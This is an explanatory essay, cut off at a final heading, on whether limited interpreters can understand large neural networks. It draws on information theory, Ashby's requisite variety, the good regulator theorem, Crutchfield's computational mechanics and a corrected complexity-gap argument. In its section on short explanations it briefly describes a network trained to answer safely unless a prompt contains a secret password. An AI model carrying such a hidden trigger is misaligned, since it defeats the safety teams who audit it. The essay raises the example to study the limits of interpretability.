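# Whether limited interpreters can understand far more complex AI systems, and what too little or too much detail costs them

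## Interpreters, systems and ways to compare their size

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained neural network does and why. A neural network is a program made of simple arithmetic steps, and its results depend on a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. The language models behind today's chatbots have billions or trillions of parameters, and a developer can print out every one of them without learning why the network gave a particular answer. People who want to know why have limited memory and time. Long before language models existed, researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) and information theory studied whether people with such limits can understand a system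 far too large to hold in mind.

Understanding a system means building a model of it, a representation that can be used to answer questions about the system. A driver's model of a car contains a few facts about pedals and a steering wheel, while a mechanic's contains many more because a mechanic has to answer harder questions. In AI, the system is the network, and the interpreter is whoever studies it, whether a person, a team or another machine. The model is the interpreter's own representation of the network, in a head, on paper or in software. AI researchers often call the network itself "the model", but here the word has that meaning only in the phrase "language model". A good model might let an interpreter predict the system's output, find the cause of an error, or change one behaviour without disturbing the rest.

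### Reading the weights

The crudest way to compare interpreter and system is to count bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and twenty well-chosen questions can single out one item among about a million, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, do the count in an appendix. They take their reading speed, 238 words a minute, from Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), which pools 190 studies with 18,573 participants; most adults read English non-fiction at somewhere between 175 and 300 words a minute. Suzuki and Wang allow 4.6 characters to a word, and their total works out at 7 bits to a character, the width of the basic ASCII code. For someone who reads around the clock:

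- 238 words × 525,600 minutes ≈ 125 million words a year
- 125 million words × 4.6 characters × 7 bits ≈ 4 billion bits a year
- 7 billion parameters × 4 bits each = 28 billion bits

The reader needs seven years without sleep to read a network that Suzuki and Wang call extremely small by the standards of 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's launch post. At the same 4 bits each, that is 11.2 trillion bits, or about 2,800 years of reading. People can memorize far less than they can read. Suzuki and Wang use a record of 70,000 digits for reciting pi. At about 3.3 bits per decimal digit, that is about 233,000 bits, and the small network is 120,000 times larger.

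Seven years is probably too low, because it counts each character as 7 bits, the space it takes up in a file. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collected measurements of typing, video games, blindfolded puzzle-solving and memory contests, and put human throughput at about 10 bits a second. The champion at memorising strings of binary digits, which like weights have little pattern to exploit, managed about 5. The paper's table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, so 10 is a rough figure and people can exceed it. Still, at 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in about 30 billion bits in a hundred years, which is the size of one very small network.

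Suzuki and Wang use the figures to dismiss the trivial answer that a network's published weights, together with the code that runs them, explain it. Weights and code fix the network's behaviour on every input, so in a formal sense they are a complete explanation, but nobody can use them as one. The figures do not show that every useful explanation must be long. Zheng and Meister estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits a second, of which behaviour uses ten. People already manage this ratio of a hundred million to one by discarding almost all of that input.

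Interpreters run a network on chosen inputs, look for patterns in its internal activity, and interfere with a pattern to see whether the output changes, rather than reading the weights from first to last. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares this to fluid dynamics, where the Navier–Stokes equations describe how water flows while ignoring its particles. In Sarkar's view, an interpreter can have every parameter value and still lack an explanation, or have a decent higher-level explanation without any of those values.

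### Why parameter count is a poor ruler

A description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a fixed code. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 2^226 different orders, so recording the order of a shuffled pack takes about 226 bits. The length depends on both the cards and the code, so a code with a short word for "factory order" can record the order of a new pack in far fewer bits.

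Kolmogorov complexity removes most of that dependence. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the object:

C(y) = min { length of p : U(p) = y }

where U is some fixed general-purpose computer and p ranges over its programs. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the string "01" written out a million times. It has two million characters, and a one-line program prints it. Two million coin flips would almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of flips. The digits of pi look like coin flips, and yet a few lines of code generate as many of them as anyone wants, so the memory champion's 233,000 bits had a very short description all along. The drawback is that no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone can prove that an object is simple by exhibiting a short program for it, but there is no general way to certify that no shorter program exists.

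A network with 7 billion parameters could lie anywhere between these cases. Its file size depends on how precisely the weights are stored. It takes up 112 billion bits in the common 16-bit format, 56 billion at 8 bits and 28 billion at 4. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that rounding the weights to 8 bits loses no stored knowledge, so at least half of the 16-bit file is not needed to store facts.

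Estimates of how much information a parameter holds vary with the experimental set-up. *Physics of Language Models* reports about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or 14 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter network, but only 0.7 bits per parameter when each parameter is rounded to 4 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so anything the networks retained had to be memorised. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a working range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the small networks in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which had to memorise random labels, held only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

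None of these figures measures how hard a network is to understand. The full description of a network filled with random strings cannot be short, but there is nothing in it to understand beyond the fact that it is a lookup table. Morris and colleagues also found that once the data exceed a network's capacity, the network memorises less of individual examples and begins to generalise. The same number of parameters can therefore hold many unrelated facts or a compact rule, and an interpreter's task is very different in each case.

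Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of how much computation a model does. Kimi K3 has 896 sub-networks called experts and activates only 16 at a time, so most of its parameters are unused at any given step. Suzuki and Wang point out that language models also reuse the same parameters many times while producing an answer, which makes the computation larger than the parameter count suggests.

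### Features, circuits and faithfulness

Much recent work describes a network in terms of features rather than parameters. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's internal activity that represents something, such as a pattern that appears whenever the text is about the sea. At each step the activity is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and researchers hope that this list is a sum of a few meaningful patterns.

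A sparse autoencoder finds features in a network's activity. It is a second network, trained to rewrite that activity as a handful of active features from a large dictionary. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats this as sending a message, in which the sender names the active features and their strengths, and the receiver rebuilds the activity from them. Suppose the activity is 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, about 65,500 bits in all, and the dictionary has a million features, of which 50 are active. Naming a feature takes 20 bits and its strength perhaps 8, so the message has 50 × 28 = 1,400 bits, plus whatever it takes to correct the error. The explanation of each input is therefore short, but the receiver also needs the dictionary. Its million patterns of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits come to about 66 billion bits, more than twice the size of the original network if that has 7 billion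 parameters at 4 bits each.

This is also why counting active features is not enough. A dictionary with a separate entry for every input ever seen would need only one active feature at a time, but it would explain nothing. *Interpretability as Compression* proposes minimising description length directly, and reports that this gives more intuitive features than maximising sparsity when the two goals conflict. Its demonstration uses MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, which is a much simpler task than modelling language.

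*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied networks whose one task was to output the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but with 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes 64^4, or about 17 million, runs. An interpreter who knows that one part of the network locates the largest number and another part copies it to the output can check the parts separately. In the experiments, more understanding of this kind gave shorter proofs. However, small leftover errors with no discernible structure accumulated and weakened the guarantee, even in a one-layer network doing a toy task.

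The same method can be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a checking program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong about how the network works, the bound is loose.

The bound applies to faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the system does. Suppose a network decides on loans, and the explanation is "it refuses anyone earning less than 20,000". If that matches 97 decisions in 100, it is fairly faithful to the network's behaviour. But it may be quite unfaithful to the mechanism, since the network might be using postcodes that correlate with low incomes. The explanation would then fail for a rich applicant in a poor district. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*,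 argue that faithfulness is well defined because trained networks contain implicit explanations that an interpreter can extract. Suzuki and Wang set a stricter standard. They count a text as a completely faithful explanation if a fixed program can use it to compute the system's output probabilities for every input, to any precision. They prove that such a text cannot be short if the system performs well in a complex environment.

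### The limited interpreter

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon coined "bounded rationality", the usual term for how limited minds choose as well as their time, memory and computation allow. A chess player cannot follow every line of play to the end, so they examine a few promising moves and pick one that looks good enough. An interpreter also has limited time, memory and computation, so we can ask what a network would have to be like for such an interpreter to understand it.

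*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines a "bounded formal user" as someone with a fixed vocabulary, a way of deciding how well each word applies to an object, and a limit on computation. Such a user might judge an object round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and so "small and round" to degree 0.27. The paper counts a system as interpretable for this user when three premises hold. First, the words must mean the same thing for the system and the user, so that what the user calls round is also round for the system. Second, the words must determine the output. If the system classifies something as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture must not change the classification. Third, the system may combine words only in ways the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions even if each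 condition is clear.

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design, and they report language models built to their constraints that match ordinary ones. This result concerns networks designed with the user in mind. It is less useful to an interpreter who receives a finished network trained without such constraints, though they also apply their tests to networks of that kind. Their definition of interpretability is relative to the user, who may be an expert, a group or another AI, so a rule that one user cannot follow may be easy for another.

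Sarkar's 2022 essay took a gloomier view of the same limits. Earlier research had found that explanations with too much information overwhelm their audience. If explanations can hold only so much and networks keep growing, explanations must compress and omit more with every generation. Sarkar described this as a race against complexity that explanation may never win. He thought losing it was less serious than it sounds, because most uses of AI are mundane and people explain each other's behaviour well enough without access to neurons, as when someone says they were late because their bus was cancelled. The essay was written before chatbots came into wide use, and its claim about low stakes has aged less well than its argument about compression.

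### Length, computation and upkeep

The image of a race conflates three limits that can occur separately: the size of an explanation, the difficulty of finding it, and how often it must be found again. For example, the complete explanation of how to open a safe with a six-digit code is the code itself, about 20 bits, which anyone can remember. Finding the code without help may take a million attempts. If the owner changes it every week, whoever wants to keep access has to repeat the search every week.

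An interpreter can hold only an explanation of limited length. The reading and memory figures concern this limit, as does the theorem of Suzuki and Wang, who state that they did not consider computing time. A proof that an explanation must be long applies however clever or fast the interpreter is, but a proof that a short one exists doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it.

Besides limited memory, an interpreter has limited computation for finding an explanation. Someone who sees 70,000 digits of pi without knowing where they come from could search for a long time before finding the few lines of code that produce them. More computing power helps with the search, but it doesn't ease the memory limit unless the interpreter is itself a machine with a larger memory.

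Building a model of the right size and keeping it up to date also takes data and energy. A more detailed model needs more data because there is more to establish by observation, and retraining the system can suddenly make part of that work obsolete. Sarkar notes that explanations require labour, storage, computing time and electricity, and that the material behind a network is too large to inspect. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about 245 billion words, which would take a thousand people nearly four years to read at eight hours a day. A bigger budget can ease these practical limits, but not a limit set by a theorem about length.

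People who disagree about whether advanced AI can be understood often have different limits in mind. Some hold that complete understanding is impossible, because any explanation that left nothing out would be too long to use or too hard to find. Others reply that nobody needs complete understanding, because a coarse model is enough to answer the questions that matter and can require few resources however large the system grows. A third group would have machines do the interpreting, since their memory and speed can grow with the systems they study, but people would then have to decide whether to believe them.

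## The case that an interpreter's model must grow with the system

The oldest argument that larger systems need larger models comes from cybernetics, and it concerns control rather than explanation. A thermostat or a pilot has to hold something steady despite disturbances, and if those disturbances take many forms, the controller needs many different responses. An interpreter who hopes to correct a network's errors is also a controller, and has to know which error is occurring to choose the right correction.

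### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby set out the argument as a game. Player D, the disturbance, chooses a row of the table below. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and chooses a column. R wins if the row and column meet at the letter a.

| D's choice | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering row 1 with column β, row 2 with column α and row 3 with column γ. If R can no longer use column γ, row 3 yields only b or c, so R loses whenever D chooses row 3.

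No column in this table contains the same letter twice, so two rows that R answers with the same column always produce different outcomes. Suppose a larger table of this kind has 12 rows and 4 columns. However R plays, at least one column has to serve three or more rows, so at least three different outcomes can occur. Write V for variety, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, and E for the outcomes. Dividing 12 by 4 then becomes a subtraction:

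V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

To hold the outcome to a single value, the regulator R needs at least as much variety as the disturbances D. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, subtract a further term, K, for buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances. A tortoise's shell, one of Ashby's examples, reduces the harm from bites and blows to almost nothing without the tortoise needing any information about them, whereas a fencer without armour has to watch every move. Cutting a network off from the internet similarly blocks a range of harms, including some that nobody has understood.

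The condition about columns matters because one reply can sometimes handle several disturbances. In a puzzle of Ashby's, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks cover three guests. R has to match only the number of disturbances that need different replies, which may be far smaller than the total. A network might go wrong in a million ways, but if the interpreter can only release an answer or block it, one bit of variety in the reply is enough. Choosing correctly between the two may still be very hard, and the law sets no limit on that difficulty.

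In the same book, Ashby says that anyone facing a system too large to take in should give up trying to know all of it and look for partial knowledge that is sufficient for the purpose. An engineer who builds a bridge, for example, ignores the atoms in the girders. Ashby never concluded that an observer must match the whole system.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove the stronger claim that a regulator that does its job as well and as simply as possible must be a model of what it regulates.

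The argument concerns a regulator that senses the cause of trouble directly. A cow in an icy draught starts to produce heat when its skin feels the cold, before its blood cools. A regulator that responds only to errors, such as a drop in blood temperature, can never remove all the variation, because some error has to occur before it acts.

Let S be the event in the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome, which depends only on R and S. A regulator is then a list of probabilities p(R | S), one set for each event it might see. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

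H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log2 p(z)

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes spread out. The best regulators are those with the lowest H(Z). The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that one of the best regulators, on seeing some event s, sometimes takes action r1 and sometimes r2, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. Shift a little probability towards the action whose outcome is already the more common one overall. The outcomes become more unequal, which always lowers the entropy.
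3. The regulator was therefore not one of the best after all. So whatever a best regulator does on seeing s, the outcome must be the same.
4. If several actions lead to that one outcome, drop all but one of them. H(Z) does not change. Repeat this for every event, and the regulator that remains has exactly one action for each event, so R = h(S) for some function h.

Ashby's table illustrates the second step. Suppose the three rows are equally likely and R plays perfectly except on row 1, where it chooses between α and β by coin toss. The outcome is then a five times in six and b once in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If R always answers row 1 with β, the outcome is always a and the entropy falls to zero.

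Conant and Ashby argued that the regulator models the system through the function h, and concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. They conceded that regulators that aren't models may be just as successful, but called them unnecessarily complex. They also noted that if the system's statistics drift, the regulator's model has to change too. An interpreter's model likewise has to change when a developer retrains a network.

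The theorem's weak point is that h may map many events to the same action. If one column of a table contains only a's, the simplest optimal regulator chooses that column whatever happens, so h is constant. This regulator counts as a model under the theorem, even though it holds no information about the system.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the 1970 paper's title and summary the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. Because the regulator in its proof receives the system's state directly, one that copies its input to its output would count as a model. Wentworth fixes the proof so that the regulator has only indirect evidence of that state. Even then, the proof shows only that the best regulator behaves as if it first works out the system's state and then acts on it, not that it must do so internally.

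Other readers have found further faults. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one objected that low entropy does not guarantee a good result, since a regulator that lets the streets fill with rubbish every day has a perfectly predictable outcome. Wentworth replied that a suitably constructed outcome variable can turn maximising a score into minimising entropy, but agreed that the original proof does not cover this. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the entropy version to regulators with imperfect knowledge, a case about which Wentworth had been unsure. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) dismisses the theorem as of little use for neural networks because its premises are so unlikely to hold in practice. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that many artificial creatures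 perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a weaker statement, that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having a model of its environment.

### When an interpreter has to keep a model

Wentworth then asked under what conditions a regulator really needs a model inside it. In the repaired version, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator first observes some data X about the system S, keeps a summary M and discards the rest. Later a second input Y arrives and settles what the regulator has to achieve. It then acts on M and Y alone. Wentworth imposes four conditions:

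- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to store what it learned from X until Y arrives.
- Storage is costly, so M holds no more information than those decisions require.
- Y can pose a wide enough range of problems. Whenever two observations support different beliefs about the system, some value of Y makes different actions best.

Under these conditions, two observations x and x′ leave the same summary exactly when they support the same probabilities for the system's state:

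M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

If two observations imply different probabilities for the system's state, some later problem calls for different actions, and a regulator with the same summary for both would get it wrong. If the probabilities are the same, no later problem can separate the two observations, and storing the difference is wasteful. The summary therefore encodes everything the observations reveal about the system and nothing else. Such a summary fits the word "model" much better than a function that may be constant.

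Suppose a network has 20 independent yes-or-no properties, and an interpreter may inspect it only once. Someone will later ask about one of the properties. The answer is one bit, but the interpreter has to store all 20 because it doesn't know which one it will need. With 20 million properties, it would have to store 20 million bits. If the interpreter knows beforehand that the question will be about property 7, one bit is enough however large the network is. The repaired theorem therefore supports the argument for growth only to the extent that the questions are open-ended.

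An interpreter can also usually avoid the second condition, because a network's weights stay on disk and it can examine them after a question comes up. This saves memory but requires a search, so it doesn't help a monitor that has a few seconds to decide whether to stop an action.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming perfect decisions or minimal storage. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, which it can observe fully, and with rules that stay fixed. It can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They show how to recover the rules of the world from the agent's choices alone. The method is to offer it either-or goals. Each choice reveals which option has the better chance of success, and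 enough choices pin down the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 steps and 0.024 for one that can handle 1,001. An interpreter who wants to steer a network through long sequences of behaviour is in the agent's position, with the network as the world, and needs a more accurate model as the sequences get longer. The bound is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the permitted error at 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be this competent and know almost nothing about the rare event, which is a problem if that is the event a safety team cares about. Richens and colleagues also prove that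 agents concerned only with the next step don't need to contain any such model, even if they act perfectly.

The assumptions of full observation and fixed rules fit a small test world much better than they fit a chatbot in use. Still, the result supports the old claim more strongly than the 1970 proof does, because it links the accuracy of the model to the difficulty of the task. It doesn't establish how large the model must be. A world with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities if each needs its own entry, but many of those states may behave alike. A count of what an interpreter has to remember should therefore merge the states whose differences never matter.

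### Causal states and the smallest best predictor

The physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues developed computational mechanics to do this merging. Crutchfield's essay *Requisite Complexity* presents it as part of a modern reading of Conant and Ashby's article, and the fullest early account is Crutchfield (1994), in *The Calculi of Emergence*. An observer receives an endless stream of symbols and wants to predict the rest of it. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

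past ~ past′ if and only if P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

An observer who knows the current causal state can forget everything else about the past and predict just as well. One who confuses two causal states will sometimes predict worse. The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, make up the epsilon-machine, which is the smallest of the best predictors. The average memory it needs is the statistical complexity,

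C = −Σ p(state) log2 p(state)

where p(state) is the share of time the stream spends in each causal state. Crutchfield pairs it with the entropy rate, the unpredictability per symbol that remains even for the best predictor.

| Stream | Causal states | Bits stored | Unpredictable bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cycle of period p | p | log2 p | 0 |
| Never two zeros in a row | 2 | 0.918 | 2/3 |

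Past tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one, so all pasts fall into one causal state and there is nothing worth remembering. A record of a million tosses almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but the coin's statistical complexity is zero. Statistical complexity leaves out pure chance, which nobody can predict and an interpreter has no reason to store.

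A repeating cycle is the opposite case. Once the observer knows the current position in the cycle, the future is certain. If the cycle has p equally likely positions, the observer needs log2 p bits of memory to track it, or about 2.8 bits for the days of the week.

In the third stream, each symbol is 0 or 1 with equal chance, except that a 1 always follows a 0. Only the last symbol matters. Either it was a 0 and the next symbol is certain, or it was a 1 and the next symbol is a coin toss. Let q be the share of time spent just after a 0. The stream gets there from half of its visits to the other state, so q = (1 − q)/2, which gives q = 1/3. The stream spends the remaining 2/3 of its time in the coin-toss state. The memory needed is

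−(2/3) log2 (2/3) − (1/3) log2 (1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

and the unpredictability is one bit for two-thirds of the time and none for the rest, an average of 2/3 of a bit per symbol.

Statistical complexity counts only the working memory, meaning what the observer must carry from one symbol to the next. It omits the rulebook, which lists the states and what follows each of them. If a patternless string of a million symbols repeats forever, an interpreter needs only 20 bits to keep track of its position, but about a million more to store the string itself.

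### A two-state source that needs infinitely many states

An observer can need more than two states to model a system that has only two, as an example from Crutchfield shows. A source has two hidden states, A and B, and at each step it moves to A or B with equal probability, regardless of its current state. It emits a 0 when it moves from B to A, and a 1 on every other move. After a 0 the source is in A, and every move out of A emits a 1, so the source never produces two zeros in a row. It allows exactly the same sequences as the third stream in the table, but with different probabilities.

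The observer sees only the symbols. Just after a 0, the source is certainly in A. After one further 1 it is equally likely to be in A or B, after two the odds favour B by 2 to 1, and after k of them by k to 1. B emits a 0 half the time, so the chance that the next symbol is a 0 is

k / (2(k + 1))

This runs 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. Each value of k gives a different prediction, so each is a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many. Even an observer with the complete diagram of A and B needs all of these states to predict as well as possible from the symbols.

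Crutchfield attributes the infinite model to the observer's instrument, which uses the same symbol for three different moves. The sequence of hidden states is a fair coin, with one causal state and no memory. An observer who could see the current hidden state would not need to count anything, and would have 0.5 bits of uncertainty per symbol, compared with 0.678 for the best observer of the symbols alone. This is a small argument for looking inside a neural network, because a model built from the outside can be far larger than the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

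Perfect prediction requires infinitely many states, but the average memory is only 2.71 bits. Long runs of 1s are rare, so the observer is nearly always in one of the first few states. Tracking fewer states barely worsens prediction here. An observer who remembers only whether the last symbol was a 0 needs 0.81 bits of memory and faces 0.689 bits of unpredictability, about a hundredth of a bit more than the perfect predictor. By contrast, Crutchfield describes other sources with a handful of hidden states whose causal states form a fractal or fill a continuous region. The statistical complexity of these sources is infinite.

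### Moving to a richer kind of model

Within one kind of model, an observer trades size against error. Crutchfield was more interested in what to do when the model keeps growing no matter how much data comes in. His remedy was to switch to a different kind of model. For the two-state source, the observer can replace the infinite list of states with the formula above for the chance of a 0 and a counter that goes up by one at every 1 and resets to zero at every 0. The rules then fit on one line, but the working memory does not shrink, because the counter holds the same information as the causal states and sometimes reaches large numbers.

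A harder case comes from the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with rx(1 − x) for some fixed r, and repeats. The observer records only a 0 for each number in the lower half of the range and a 1 for each number in the upper half. The stream of 0s and 1s settles into a cycle for some values of r and is chaotic for others. At the value where chaos first sets in, Crutchfield's procedure built a machine with 47 states, and the number of states grew without limit as the procedure used longer stretches of the stream.

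The large machine turned out to have a regular layout, and following how it grew led to a finite replacement. Keep two strings, A and B, which start as 0 and 1. At each step, replace A with two copies of B, and replace B with B followed by A, using the old strings both times:

- A = 0, B = 1
- A = 11, B = 10
- A = 1010, B = 1011
- A = 10111011, B = 10111010

Two short rules now replace infinitely many states. The strings double in length at every step, so here too the memory has to grow while the rules stay fixed.

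Crutchfield turns this into a general procedure. The observer starts with the simplest kind of model and improves it until its size approaches the observer's capacity. The observer then looks for regularities among the model's states and treats those regularities as the states of a richer kind of model, stopping at the first kind that gives a finite description. An observer who never moves to a richer kind of model will keep seeing some of the system's regular behaviour as noise.

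Nothing guarantees that the step will succeed. Crutchfield points out that nobody has a complete list of the devices, such as counters and string rules, that a richer model might need, so discovering one always involves some unguided search. Two cellular automata show how much the results can vary. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together according to their own value and those of their two neighbours. Rule 18's pattern looks like a tangle until the observer notices large regions where every other cell is 0 and the rest are random. Filtering out those regions leaves only a few defects that wander at random and vanish when they meet, so the description is short and finite. Rule 54 is just as small a rule, but the same filtering reveals several kinds of moving particle that interact in complicated ways, and in 1994 Crutchfield had no complete description of them.

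### Structure, size and the rulebook

A system with more parts does not always need a larger model. Crutchfield's example of a large system that is not complex is an ideal gas, which has a vast number of molecules but no structure beyond their randomness. Similarly, a billion extra parameters that never affect a network's output would add nothing to what an interpreter has to know. A small system can also need a large model, as with the two-state source, whose perfect observer needs infinitely many states.

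An interpreter's model must grow with the number of differences that matter for the predictions the interpreter has to make. More capable networks probably contain more of these differences. For example, a language model that tracks which character in a story knows a secret will continue two stories differently where a cruder one would treat them alike, so an exact predictor of the better network must also track who knows the secret. The argument for growth therefore looks sound for anyone who wants exact prediction across every kind of question.

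It is less obvious which part of the interpreter's model has to grow. Suppose a language model reads at most 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000. Nothing earlier can affect its next output, so a perfect observer never has to carry more than those tokens, or about 133,000 bits. The weights of the small network in the earlier reading example came to 28 billion bits. Nearly all of the burden therefore lies in the rulebook, and it is an open question how short a rulebook could replace the weights. Crutchfield's cases prove that an infinite rulebook can sometimes be reduced to a line or two. But the streams in those cases came from very simple rules, so a short description existed. A network trained on a large part of everything people have written may not have one.

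## The case that no short explanation of a complex AI system can be complete

A rulebook that reproduces a network exactly cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does the same job, because the rulebook plus a fixed program for following it is itself such a program. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a theory of explanation on this fact. In the theory, an AI system is a function f that turns each input into an output, and an explanation is a second function g, simple enough for people to use, that stands in for f. Write C(f) for the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of its shortest program. Rao's complexity gap theorem is then:

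if C(g) < C(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

The proof is short. Suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then f and g would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible. (Rao's version leaves a small fixed margin between the two lengths, which the proof doesn't need.)

So if the shortest program for a network has 10 billion bits, its shortest complete explanation does too, and someone reading without sleep at the speed in the earlier example would need two and a half years to read it. Nobody knows how long the shortest program is for any large network. The weights and the code that runs them give an upper limit, but a much shorter program might exist.

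### How many inputs a short explanation gets wrong

The theorem guarantees only that a short explanation will be wrong on at least one input. A calculator could add every pair of numbers correctly except one pair of fifty-digit numbers, for which it prints a million random bits. Its shortest program would be about a million bits long, but the explanation "it adds" would be right for every other pair. Rare errors can still matter. A developer could train a network to answer safely unless the prompt contains a secret password. The explanation "it answers safely" would be wrong on only a tiny share of inputs, but a safety team would need to know about those inputs most.

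Rao also gives a lower bound on the worst error of a short explanation, but the bound is just the smallest possible change to a single output. For a system that answers yes or no, this means the explanation gets at least one answer wrong. If the outputs are probabilities, the bound is zero, because probabilities can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The bound doesn't rise in either case as the explanation gets shorter.

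A system's complexity alone does not determine how many inputs a short explanation gets wrong. A yes-or-no system's answers to all its inputs can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. An explanation's predictions form another string of the same length, and its distortion is the share of positions where the two differ. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, prove that the curve relating the length of a description to its distortion can take roughly any shape, depending on the original string.

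Two equally complex systems can differ greatly in how accurate a short explanation of them can be. For example, two systems might each answer 0 or 1 to a million inputs. The first gives 100,000 patternless answers followed by 900,000 zeros. The second also has 100,000 patternless answers, but repeats each one for ten inputs in a row. Both have a complexity of about 100,000 bits. "It always answers 0" is wrong on only about 5% of the first system's inputs, whereas any explanation of a few hundred bits is wrong on nearly half of the second's.

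### Functions with no pattern

The worst case for an interpreter is a system whose answers have no pattern. Suppose a system takes n-bit inputs, and a coin toss decides its yes-or-no answer to each of the 2^n possible inputs. Rao claims that, almost certainly, every explanation of up to nearly 2^n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

The claim is too strong. An explanation can store 60% of the table and give the same answer for all the remaining inputs, whichever is more common among them. This explanation is 40% shorter than the table, well inside the stated range, and is wrong on at most 20% of the inputs.

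The mistake is in a counting step. Rao's proof runs as follows:

1. Any one explanation agrees with a random table on about half the inputs. The chance that it agrees on three-quarters or more is at most e^(−2^n/8), which is about 2^(−0.18 × 2^n).
2. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of k bits or less.
3. The chance that any of them agrees on three-quarters is therefore at most 2^(k + 1 − 0.18 × 2^n).

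The last expression is tiny as long as k stays clearly below 0.18 × 2^n. Above that, it exceeds 1 and is useless as a bound on a probability. Rao treats it as tiny all the way up to 2^n.

Rate-distortion theory, which deals with the fewest bits that keep distortion under a chosen level, gives the exact threshold. It uses the entropy of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p:

h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p)

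As Vereshchagin and Vitányi show, about 2^(h(1/4) × 2^n) tables differ from a given one in a quarter of their entries or fewer, and h(1/4) is 0.811. There are 2^(2^n) tables in all. A list of explanations that leaves no table more than a quarter wrong must therefore have at least 2^(0.189 × 2^n) entries, and they prove that a list only slightly longer is enough. Picking one entry from the list takes about 0.189 × 2^n bits. For n = 20 that is about 198,000 bits, against 1,048,576 for the whole table. The same calculation gives the cost of other levels of accuracy:

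| Share of inputs the explanation gets right | Bits needed for a random table with 1,048,576 entries |
|---|---|
| 50% | almost none |
| 75% | 198,000 |
| 90% | 557,000 |
| 99% | 964,000 |
| 100% | 1,048,576 |

The corrected result still supports the case against short explanations, because being right 99% of the time requires keeping 92% of the table. But the theorem applies only to systems with nothing to explain except a list of answers. It does not cover a network that does well on inputs it has never seen, because such a network must have picked up some pattern.

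### Smooth functions of many inputs

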